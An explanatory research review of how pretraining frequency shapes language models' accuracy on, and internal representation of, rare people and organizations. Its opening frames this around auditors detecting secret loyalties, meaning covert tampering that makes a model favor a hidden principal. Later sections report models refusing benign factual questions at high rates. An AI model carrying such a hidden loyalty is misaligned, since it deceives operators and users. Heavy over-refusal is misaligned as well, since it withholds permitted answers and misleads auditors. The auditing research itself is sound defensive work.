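# How pretraining frequency shapes the way language models represent rare entities

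## What is a rare entity, and what makes its representation strong or weak?

A large language model learns most of what it can repeat about people, companies and places from its training text, where a few names appear hundreds of millions of times and most hardly ever appear. An entity is the particular person, organization, place or work that a name refers to. It is rare, or belongs to the long tail, if the training text seldom mentions it. Rarity affects both whether the model answers questions about the entity correctly and how it represents information about the entity internally.

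How a model internally represents rare entities matters for auditing. An auditor checking whether someone has tampered with a model so that it quietly favors one party can question the model, and can also look inside it for signs that it treats one name differently from others. Developing such a search requires test names, and the convenient ones are famous, such as governments, large firms and heads of state. A search that works on those names may not work on a rare one, such as a regional construction company, if the model represents rare entities differently.

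*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a secret loyalty as a disposition, undisclosed to the model's operators, auditors or users, to advance a specific actor's interests. The paper calls for research on this kind of tampering. The actor is the principal, for instance an adversary state or an executive at an AI company. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on detection, such a model must in some form represent who the principal is and what the principal wants. The essay proposes that auditors work through a list of plausible principals, mostly prominent ones such as states, major corporations and powerful individuals. It is open to dispute how obscure a principal can be before a model knows too little about its identity and goals. One reader replied that models already know enough about very obscure organizations,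 and had to invent a pipefitters' union in Birmingham to find a case where they would not.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a vast quantity of text. A training program compares these predictions with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual text slightly more probable. The procedure does not label names, and a fact about a person can affect the parameters only through passages that state or imply it.

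Language models predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives common English words their own token and breaks unusual strings into several. "Paris" may be a single token, while an uncommon surname may take four or five, each of which also occurs in unrelated words. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists this splitting among the obstacles to learning about rare entities.

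The model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. In Llama-2 7B, an openly available model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer updates the vector with information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and most research on how models represent entities involves measuring or altering hidden states.

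The layers of Llama-2 7B separate mentions of Georgia the country from mentions of Georgia the US state. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden states for the two groups and found them mixed together before the first layer but clearly separated by layer 8. The researchers used the hidden state at the last token of the name, where earlier work had found that information about an entity collects. Because the model processes text from left to right, they also fed in each sentence twice and used the second occurrence of the name, so that its hidden state could reflect the whole sentence.

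### How uneven the mentions are

Researchers can count mentions only where a developer has published the training text, as the Allen Institute for AI has done for its OLMo models. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in the corpus for OLMo-2. China appears about 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Luxembourg has about one sixty-fifth of China's mentions, but still far more than the least mentioned country or territory, which appears about 8,600 times less often than the most mentioned one.

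People are rarer than countries. For one set of experiments, Chan and colleagues sampled about a billion tokens from the same corpus. In that sample, the most mentioned country appears 165,998 times and the least mentioned appears 26 times. The most mentioned person on their list appears 9,598 times, and the least mentioned does not appear at all, even though everyone on the list is notable.

Wikipedia's coverage of entities is similarly skewed. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled roughly 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities throughout English Wikipedia. About 13,000 of those entities have more than 1,000 hyperlinks pointing to them, while about 3.2 million have between one and ten. A firm that appears on the web only in a company register and a few local news items would rank below nearly all of these entities.

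### Measures of rarity

Badhe and colleagues note that the literature has no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, and different studies use different numbers to measure rarity. The choice matters because two measures can rank the same two people in opposite orders.

The simplest measure of an entity's rarity is how often the training text mentions it, but mentions are hard to count. "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal, and a passage about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". Gottesman and colleagues checked how many of the passages returned by a text search mentioned the intended entity. As the searches returned more passages, accuracy fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the standard name and to 27% for a looser search that also accepted aliases. Their index, which links every mention to an entity's identification number, stayed above 97%. Errors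 in string counts affect rare entities most. For an obscure man called John Kennedy, for example, the count would include mentions of his famous namesakes.

A co-occurrence count records how many training documents or sequences contain two entities together, such as a person and a birthplace. It approximates how often the text states a particular fact, so it can show that a fact is rare even when the name is common. For example, a footballer may appear in ten thousand match reports while only two pages mention the player's birthplace. Gottesman and colleagues tested how closely five measures tracked a model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity. The measures were the co-occurrence count, the separate mention counts for the subject and the answer, and the page views of each. Co-occurrence tracked accuracy most closely, both for that model and for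 three models that other groups had trained on much broader text.

Co-occurrence counts also predict what happens inside the model better than counts of single terms do. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about two trillion tokens of training text for some 10,000 names and other terms. They then measured how reliably they could change a model's answer by editing a hidden state. Success correlated at 0.82 with the co-occurrence of subject and answer, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the answer. The correlations compare whole relations, such as countries and their currencies, so they do not show whether one person is represented more strongly than another.

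Few models have published training text. For the rest, only the developer can count how often an entity appears, so other researchers use popularity as a proxy, usually the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. Page views measure how often people look up an entity, which is only loosely related to how often it is written about. An actor in a current hit series may get more page views than a nineteenth-century botanist named in thousands of species descriptions, but the botanist's name may appear more often in the training text.

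Another proxy is the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia and stores facts in the form "place of birth: Lyon". This number depends heavily on who has filled in the database. Automated imports have created entries for many asteroids and proteins, and these can easily be longer than the entry for a living mayor. Gottesman and colleagues did not include statement counts in their comparison, so their results don't show how this proxy would rank against the others.

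Both proxies work only for entities that have an entry somewhere. A person without a Wikipedia page has no page views, and the annotations in *LMEnt* cover only entities with an identifier in Wikipedia's own system. Other selection rules exclude more rare entities. Sakata and colleagues, for example, dropped every entity with fewer than five examples in their test data, since an average over so few hidden states could mislead. Such precautions are sensible, but they mean that the "rare" people in most studies still have an encyclopedia article, even if few readers look them up, while most of the world's people and firms are rarer than that.

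### Four senses of a strong representation

Researchers may use any of four tests to judge whether a model's representation of an entity is strong or weak. One is accuracy, meaning whether the model answers questions about the entity correctly. This is the only test that doesn't require access to the model's internals, and the one for which the effect of rarity is best documented.

Another test is whether a property of the entity can be read from the hidden state. The usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to hidden states after the model's own training is over. To build one for "born in France", they collect hidden states for many names, label each name yes or no, and fit the formula

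$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and applies the function $\sigma$, which maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The result $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the person was born in France. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If the probe also works on names not used to fit it, the property has a linear representation.

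Sakata and colleagues used linear probes to identify which entity a mention referred to. The probes reached an F1 score of about 0.9 (1 means no missed or false identifications), even after the researchers had compressed each hidden state to 20 numbers. Having very different names can weaken an entity's representation, as can having few mentions. On a related measure of how tightly an entity's mentions cluster, Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for the Spanish basketball club Saski Baskonia, which some texts call Taugrés, a name that shares almost no letters with the first.

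A stricter test is whether editing the hidden state changes the answer. Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a model should continue with "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues edited the hidden state for Miles Davis to try to make the model continue with "guitar" instead. They call the share of such edits that succeed "causality". A high score is evidence that the model uses the information in the place where the researchers found it. A probe cannot show this, because it may detect information that does not affect the output.

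The last sense is familiarity. A model may respond differently to a name that was frequent in its training text than to one that was rare or absent, whether or not it can state any facts about either.

Sparse autoencoders cut across these distinctions. A probe requires someone to choose the property in advance and supply labels, which an auditor who does not know whom to suspect cannot easily do. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

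$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

The $d_i$ are the directions in the dictionary, often tens of thousands or more, and $b$ is again a constant. The number $a_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ in this hidden state, and training pushes nearly all of these amounts to zero. Each direction is a feature. Researchers usually describe a feature by looking at the inputs on which its amount is large, so one might be labeled "mentions of France" and another "legal language". They use features to read hidden states, and also to edit them by raising or lowering one of the amounts and passing the result back to the model.

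An entity can be strong in one of the four senses and weak in another. The difference between familiarity and accuracy is most visible early in training. Chan and colleagues gave models pairs of entities and prompted them to pick the larger country, the younger person or the wealthier university. France has three times as many mentions as Brazil but about a fifteenth of its area, so a model that goes by frequency gets that pair wrong. The earliest public version of OLMo-2 32B, saved after about 9 billion tokens of training, largely went by frequency. In 15 of 18 variants of the test, the relative frequency of the two names was the best predictor of the model's choice, ahead of the order of the names and the true values. The 15 included eight of the nine variants that called for the smaller or lesser item, where the more frequent name is typically the wrong answer. Chan and colleagues leave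 to future work the question of whether some direction in the hidden states tracks frequency.

How easily an entity can be identified from the hidden states also varies by layer. In Llama-2 7B, the hidden states for differently worded mentions of the same entity grouped together better at layer 8 than at layers 16 and 32. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the later layers shift toward predicting the next word and keep entities somewhat less distinct. Researchers who examined only the last layers could therefore conclude that an entity was weakly represented when it was easy to identify in an earlier layer.

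Two tests of the same linear structure can disagree. Besides causality, Merullo and colleagues computed a score called faithfulness, which is how often a linear approximation of the model's computation gives the same answer as the model. They trusted it less because a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything, as models do early in training, is easy to approximate. They also found that examples the model got wrong worked as well for fitting the approximation as examples it got right. The linear structure they measured is thus a property of a relation across many entities, so the relation between musicians and their instruments can score well even if the model fails on a particular little-known musician.

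## How far does accuracy fall for little-known people and organizations?

In nearly every study, models' accuracy falls as names get rarer. The size of the drop is harder to determine because some models decline to answer when others guess, so two models that have learned the same amount can get very different scores.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, set the pattern for this research by counting the training documents relevant to each test question. To list the documents that mention each entity, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of text. The text included C4, a large collection of English web pages, and the English part of ROOTS, the corpus used to train the open BLOOM models. The run took about three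 weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the linker identifies Dante and the answer, Florence, and the program counts the documents that mention both. Kandpal and colleagues call these documents relevant, so their measure is a co-occurrence count. They attributed counts of zero to linking errors and discarded those questions. Their results therefore start at a count of one and do not cover facts that the corpus never states.

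A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving Dante's birthplace. The researchers sampled 300 questions and read one relevant document for each. They judged that 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information, so precision is about 60% if partly useful documents count. If those rates hold for rare facts, a count of ten includes three or four documents that contain enough to answer the question.

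BLOOM-176B's accuracy on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant pretraining documents rose from 10 to 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues found similar trends for GPT-Neo, another open family of models, and for Natural Questions, a set of real search engine queries.

A fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in others. When the researchers ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in each of five corpora, the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. If a model's training text is unpublished, counting documents in a public corpus should therefore give an auditor a fair idea of which facts were rare in it.

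### Why both names have to appear together

Counting mentions of a single entity is easier than counting how often two appear together, but it predicts accuracy only because well-known entities appear alongside other entities more often. Accuracy rises with the number of documents that mention the question's entity, and also with the number that mention the answer's. But when Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count had any relation to accuracy.

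A model can learn where Dante was born only from pages that connect him with Florence, so an auditor should expect gaps in what it has learned about famous people and organizations as well as obscure ones. It may also have learned one often-repeated fact about a firm and nothing else about it.

### Does rarity cause the errors?

Models do worst on questions with the fewest relevant documents, but not because those questions are more confusingly worded. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, using questions that five people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They scored one person's answers against those of the other four, and human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Because these people could read the answer in the text, the comparison doesn't show whether a rare fact is harder to guess than a common one.

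The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), sampled 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to any of them, about 30% of C4. A new model trained on the remaining text did much worse on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models answered the same questions, so the questions' wording and how easy they are to guess can't explain the drop.

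Because its corpus was smaller, the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Comparing them on untouched questions as well would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from the shorter training. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about rare facts, because the original model already got most questions with few relevant documents wrong, and the new model scored about the same on them.

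### PopQA and Head-to-Tail

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by fitting facts from Wikidata into templates such as "Who was the director of ...?" The questions cover 16 relations, including occupation, place of birth and author. The paper uses monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy for popularity, which requires no access to the training text. An answer counts as correct if it contains any of the accepted answers.

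The researchers first tested models closed-book, without documents to consult. GPT-3 davinci-003, then among OpenAI's best models, answered 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, they scored 19% and 16%. Both the researchers and Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieved text helps most on rare facts, and both groups doubted that larger models alone would close the gap.

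Even the scores of 16% and 19% probably overstate what the models had learned about these entities, because some answers can be guessed from the name. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in, and it showed no trend with popularity. For relations that are harder to guess, such as the director of a film, accuracy rose clearly with page views.

PopQA also leaves out the rarest entities. If Mallen and colleagues had sampled facts evenly, obscure subjects would have far outnumbered popular ones, so they favored names that were common in an 800-megabyte sample of C4. Their rule excluded any name that did not appear in the sample. C4 as a whole is nearly 400 times larger than the sample, so most names with only a handful of mentions in C4 would have been left out.

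Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested models on more obscure entities in *Head-to-Tail*, a benchmark of 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general topics. They ranked the entities of each type by popularity, using measures such as the number of votes on the film database IMDb, and split each ranking into three groups with equal total popularity. For films, the top group (the head) contains 767 titles, the middle group (the torso) 4,113, and the tail about 7.5 million.

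GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of questions about head entities, 33.4% about torso entities and 19.0% about tail entities. Llama 2 70B scored 16.2%, 13.2% and 6.1%. The prompt told the models to answer "unsure" if they lacked confidence, and GPT-4 declined to answer about 36% of head questions and 65% of tail questions. When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time on head questions and 54% on tail questions, so much of its fall in accuracy came from declining to answer more often. Llama 2 declined about as often on tail questions as on head questions, and the share of its answers that were right fell from 35% to 14%.

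The prompt also affects these scores by making the model more or less confident. When Sun and colleagues replaced one of the prompt's two worked examples with one from the same domain as the question, ChatGPT's accuracy on tail entities rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, but it also gave more wrong answers. The low scores on obscure entities therefore partly reflect caution, and an auditor who gets "unsure" from a model cannot conclude that it has learned nothing about the entity.

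### Results from 2026

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted the model to list every fact it has about a named entity, instead of asking it fixed questions. The model gave each fact as a short statement with a subject, a relation and an object. A separate model checked these statements against the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the statements that this reference text supports. Recall is the share of the facts in the reference text that the statements cover.

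The researchers used the number of Wikidata statements as a proxy for popularity and sampled 200 entities from each of three groups. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and DeepSeek V3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
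| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

Much like GPT-4, GPT-5.4 produces fewer of the known facts about obscure entities than about popular ones, but its statements about them are almost as reliable. DeepSeek also produces fewer, and its statements about obscure entities are less reliable. Llama 4 Scout produces so few of the known facts about any entity that popularity makes little difference.

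Giordano and Razniewski write that GPT-5.4's recall increases "sharply" with popularity. Part of that increase may come from their prompt, which tells the model to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In a separate experiment, they cut these numbers to 5 to 10 facts for popular subjects and one for obscure subjects, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 25.9% to 20.7%. That 5.2-point drop is smaller than the 14.5-point gap between the popularity groups.

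The least popular group here is not very obscure either, since every entity has a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) is one of the few studies to include subjects without a Wikipedia page. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles and checked a random sample of 1,000, of which 433 were about such subjects. Web searches found usable evidence on 311 of the 433. This evidence supported 57.6% of the model's claims and contradicted 0.6%; the rest could not be checked. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, 68.4% of claims had support and 1.2% were false.

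A current model can therefore state many correct facts about subjects too obscure for Wikipedia. But these subjects came from the model's own writing, so it was more likely than average to have learned about them. The model might do much worse on an obscure company that an auditor picked from a business register.

Models can also give fluent answers about entities they have learned nothing about. Giordano and Razniewski tried their prompt on 100 entities that do not exist, such as an invented strait. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

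In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on questions in seven tiers of difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and 67.4% in the sixth tier. In the seventh, the best models scored about 22% to 28%. The decline is partly a result of the test's design, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them. But the harder tiers also cover more obscure subjects. Among the computer scientists in the test, the median number of citations falls from 6,859 in the third tier to 325 in the seventh.

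### A cliff or a slope?

The evidence suggests that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of relevant documents. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line between the two BLOOM results rises about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents, so going from 10 documents to 100 would help as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Badhe and colleagues describe the decline in accuracy at low frequencies as non-linear, which is compatible with this pattern because a logarithmic curve is very steep near zero on an ordinary scale.

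Li found a similar pattern for computer scientists. To count as recognizing a researcher, a model had to name the person's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. Averaged over 140 models, the recognition rate was 0.07 for researchers with fewer than 100 citations, 0.16 for those with 100 to 499, and 0.24 for those with 500 to 999. It rose to 0.38 and 0.52 in the next two groups, and to 0.59 for those with 10,000 or more. No citation threshold separated the researchers that models recognized from those they did not.

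Three groups are too few to tell a real change in how fast accuracy falls from the effect of where the researchers drew the boundaries. On films, GPT-4 scored 59.3% for the head, 55.0% for the torso and only 10.9% for the tail. But the tail holds 99.94% of the titles in the database, from moderately popular films to ones that hardly anyone has voted on, and grouping them together makes a long decline look like a single drop. The groups used for GPT-5.4's recall have the opposite problem. They cover a narrow range of Wikidata statements, and most of the rise in recall comes between the middle group and the top one, which has no upper limit.

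A smooth average can still hide a cliff for each individual fact. Suppose that a model can answer a question once the number of relevant documents $n$ reaches some threshold $\theta$, and that this threshold differs from fact to fact. Accuracy at a given count is then the share of facts whose threshold is no higher than that count:

$$A(n) = \Pr(\theta \le n)$$

Accuracy would rise gradually, as it does in the data, if the threshold ranged from a few documents for some facts to many thousands for others. With a single threshold for every fact, accuracy would jump from zero to 100% at that threshold. Thresholds could plausibly vary that much, because some documents state a fact outright while others barely hint at it. Li's averages also combine models of very different sizes, which makes the rise look more gradual.

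Because accuracy falls gradually, an auditor cannot safely assume that a model has learned nothing about a possible principal, however low the document count. BLOOM-176B still answered a quarter of the questions correctly at 10 relevant documents. An average also does not show whether a model has learned a particular fact about a particular firm, so the auditor has to test the model on that fact.

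### People compared with organizations

*Beyond Questions* found that models do worse on people than on organizations. Giordano and Razniewski tested 100 entities from each of ten categories and combined precision and recall into an F1 score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.232 on people and 0.414 on organizations, DeepSeek 0.186 and 0.308, and Llama 4 Scout 0.042 and 0.088. People were the worst category for all three models.

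Refusals explain part of the difference. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, twice as many as in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it withhold personal information. But refusals do not seem to explain the whole difference. GPT-5.4's recall was 13.5% for people and 27.1% for organizations, and leaving out the 32 empty lists raises recall for people only to about 20%. DeepSeek's precision was also much lower for people, at 35.3% compared with 55.1% for organizations, and withholding information would not make the statements it did produce less accurate.

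Accuracy may be lower for people only because the people in the sample are more obscure than the organizations, since the researchers did not match the two categories for popularity. They also did not break down the popularity results by category, so it is still unknown whether accuracy falls faster for people than for organizations as mentions get rarer.

For basic facts about prominent people, accuracy may hardly fall at all. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on a sample of public figures. The models recognized nearly all of them, including those in the bottom third by page views, and gave gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time. The models could often have guessed gender from a first name, but age is harder to guess. Longer answers are harder to get right. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) found that biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B had substantially lower factual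 precision for rarely mentioned people than for frequently mentioned ones.

Sharing a name with others makes a person harder for models to recognize. After controlling for citations, Li found that models recognized 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with unusual names. Some of the measured decline in accuracy for rare entities may come from ambiguous questions. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found that less popular entities share names more often. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, for instance, and a model asked about the one in Argentina may correctly describe the one in the United States.

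Association with something well known can raise recognition of a little-known person. One researcher with 318 citations had a recognition rate of 69%, which Li attributes to a connection with IPFS, a widely used file-sharing system. Recognition was at least 86% for researchers who were linked to a very popular software tool or had their own Wikipedia page, whatever their citation count. A model might recognize the founder of an obscure company much more reliably than the company itself, or the other way round, so an auditor would need to check both names.

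A model's knowledge of an organization also depends on what people usually write about it. Li asked models for the names of institutions matching a description and for the years institutions were founded. For entities with articles in one to five language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 30% of the time and the year 26%. For those with articles in 16 or more, the figures were 73% and 47%. Most texts that mention a famous institution have no reason to say when it was founded, so models learn the name much more than the date from the extra coverage.

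Accuracy also depends on the type of organization. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the number of language editions would predict, and worse on those of museums and sports clubs. Li attributes the journal result to citations, since every reference to an article also names the journal and gives a date. The breakdown has no category for companies, the type an auditor would most want to know about.

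Refusals make it hard to compare even two models from the same developer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. The older model refused 15% of fifth-tier questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li thinks most of the drop comes from a change in when the model refuses, though the test cannot prove that the newer model still has the facts. If it does, an auditor who relied on its answers would wrongly conclude that it has no facts about many little-known people.

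## Why must a model see a fact many times to learn it?

A single mention of a fact changes a language model very little, and much of that change fades as the model trains on other text. The effect accumulates only if the fact appears again before the effect of earlier mentions has faded. Accuracy therefore rises with the number of relevant documents, but it also depends on how the mentions are worded, when they appear and what else is in the training text.

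### From one mention to a stored fact

Suppose that a batch of training text contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence". The training program adjusts every parameter slightly, in the direction that makes "Florence" more probable after the words before it. Let $\ell(q)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after some prompt $q$. In the simplest form of training, one update changes it by about

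$$\Delta \ell(q) \approx \eta \, \nabla \ell(q) \cdot \nabla \ell(B)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The list $\nabla \ell(q)$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the log-probability of the answer would rise if that parameter increased, and $\nabla \ell(B)$ gives the same for the text in the batch $B$. The product is usually positive when the batch states the fact, because changes that make the batch more probable usually make the answer more probable too. If the batch is about something else, the product may be negative, in which case the update makes the answer less probable.

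Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both effects. They resumed pretraining OLMo, an earlier model in the same family as OLMo-2, and added 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw a third of the passages once, a third ten times in the same wording, and a third ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between showings. Each step used a batch of 2,048 sequences, about 4 million tokens in total, and each passage fitted into one sequence.

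The log-probability of the correct completions jumped after each showing and then sank until the next one. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases of them, and smallest for statements that combined several sentences. To measure the decline, the researchers computed how much of the total gain was left $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

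$R$ is 1 if the whole gain remains and 0 if none does. In the 7-billion-parameter model, $R$ fell by 0.14 to 0.26 for every tenfold increase in $t$. The model therefore forgets quickly at first and more slowly later, losing about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

If that line continues downward, the gain reaches zero after between 70 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens. Chang and colleagues call this interval the "learnability threshold" and infer that a model never learns a fact whose mentions are further apart, however long it trains, because each gain disappears before the next mention. In a training run of 5 trillion tokens, the length of OLMo-2 32B's first stage, a fact would need more than about 4 to 70 evenly spaced mentions, depending on the threshold.

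Those numbers are rough. The researchers followed the decline for 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, so they extrapolated more than tenfold to estimate where it reaches zero. They also kept the spacing at 100 steps, so they did not test whether widely spaced mentions fail to add up. The curve might level off above zero, in which case even very rare mentions would have some lasting effect. The threshold also depends on training settings. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimates fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens.

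The experiment tracked probabilities rather than the model's answers, so it doesn't show how much the right answer's probability must rise before the model gives that answer. The right answer can become far more probable and still rank behind several wrong ones.

The model's checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure to a fact than its checkpoint at 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger training corpora help because they bring more facts within the threshold for learning.

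### The plateau before the first facts

A model that is new to a kind of fact may need to see many examples before it learns any of them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, usually with 44 million parameters, entirely on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and location. The models never saw the same biography twice, and the tests for each person used sentence patterns that the models had not seen for that person.

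The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Their performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of an ideal guesser with no information about individuals. They began to connect particular people with particular facts only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the training text.

Zucchet and colleagues trace the plateau to attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. To learn where someone was born, the model has to connect the birthplace with the name. Early in training, attention is spread over the whole sentence, so when the model gets a birthplace wrong, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words. Attention to the name grows during the plateau, and the corrections then reach the name. To test this, the researchers trained a new model from scratch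 with attention patterns copied from one that had passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

An uneven distribution of mentions helps at this stage. In some runs the researchers made a person's frequency fall with rank according to a power law:

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{i^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how unevenly people appear in the training data. With $\alpha = 0$ everyone appears equally often, and with $\alpha = 1$ the second person appears half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8. The model can learn how to look up a fact about a person from a few frequent names, then use the same mechanism for everyone else. But an uneven distribution also leaves fewer mentions of the rarest people, so the model learns them more slowly after the plateau. Training on a small group first and on everybody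 afterward gave better results than any fixed distribution, because it shortened the plateau without leaving too few mentions of the others.

According to Zucchet and colleagues, the final model does not retain what it saw before the end of the plateau. If large models behave the same way, they could represent two people differently even when both are mentioned equally often, because one appeared mostly in the first weeks of training. The researchers only speculate that such plateaus occur with natural text, where a model learns thousands of kinds of facts at once.

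### Why the wording has to vary

A model can see a fact many times and learn to recite it without being able to use it. A fact is encoded if the model can complete it when given text like the text it learned the fact from, and recalled if the model can also produce it when asked in other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li showed in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) that the wording of the training text can determine whether a model recalls a fact it has encoded.

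In one experiment, researchers invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. They pretrained a model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer questions about one half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half.

When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model reproduced the facts in the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came directly after the name. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes over the biographies solved the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Accuracy was 41% with five differently worded biographies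 that kept the same sentence order, and 70% with five reshufflings of the same six sentences.

Allen-Zhu and Li explained the difference by testing whether probes could read each fact from the model's hidden states at several points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding text, roughly as "the person born on this date who went to this university works here", which doesn't help when a question supplies only the name. With five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost perfect before the text had mentioned any of the facts, so the model had attached the employer to the person's name itself.

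Entities mentioned the same number of times can have very different representations. Business directories often copy one description of a small company word for word, so a hundred mentions may all use the same wording. A model trained on them might complete the description from its opening words but fail to answer a question about the company's owner. A probe applied to the company's name could fail for the same reason. To find out what the model has learned, an auditor should also try prompts that imitate the original text.

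Training on text about famous people reduces this problem for obscure ones. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li gave 100,000 "celebrities" five varied biographies each and a second group of 100,000 people one each. The model answered 4.4% of questions about the second group correctly when it trained on that group alone and 86.8% when it trained on both, although the text about the second group was the same. With more natural biographies, written by a language model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Zucchet and colleagues think their own results partly explain this, because the model learns where to look from frequent names.

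The celebrities' biographies help only with similar text. Replacing them with Wikipedia articles and books improved the model's English but not its answers about the second group. By analogy, a little-known executive with a conventional biographical note online may benefit from similar notes about famous executives, while a firm that appears only in the rows of a register may not.

### What happens to a forgotten fact

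New facts can displace old ones, at least for a while. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns stayed stable, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's hidden state separately and seem to hold many of the associations between names and facts. Mixing in text about the old people made the drop smaller and helped the model recover.

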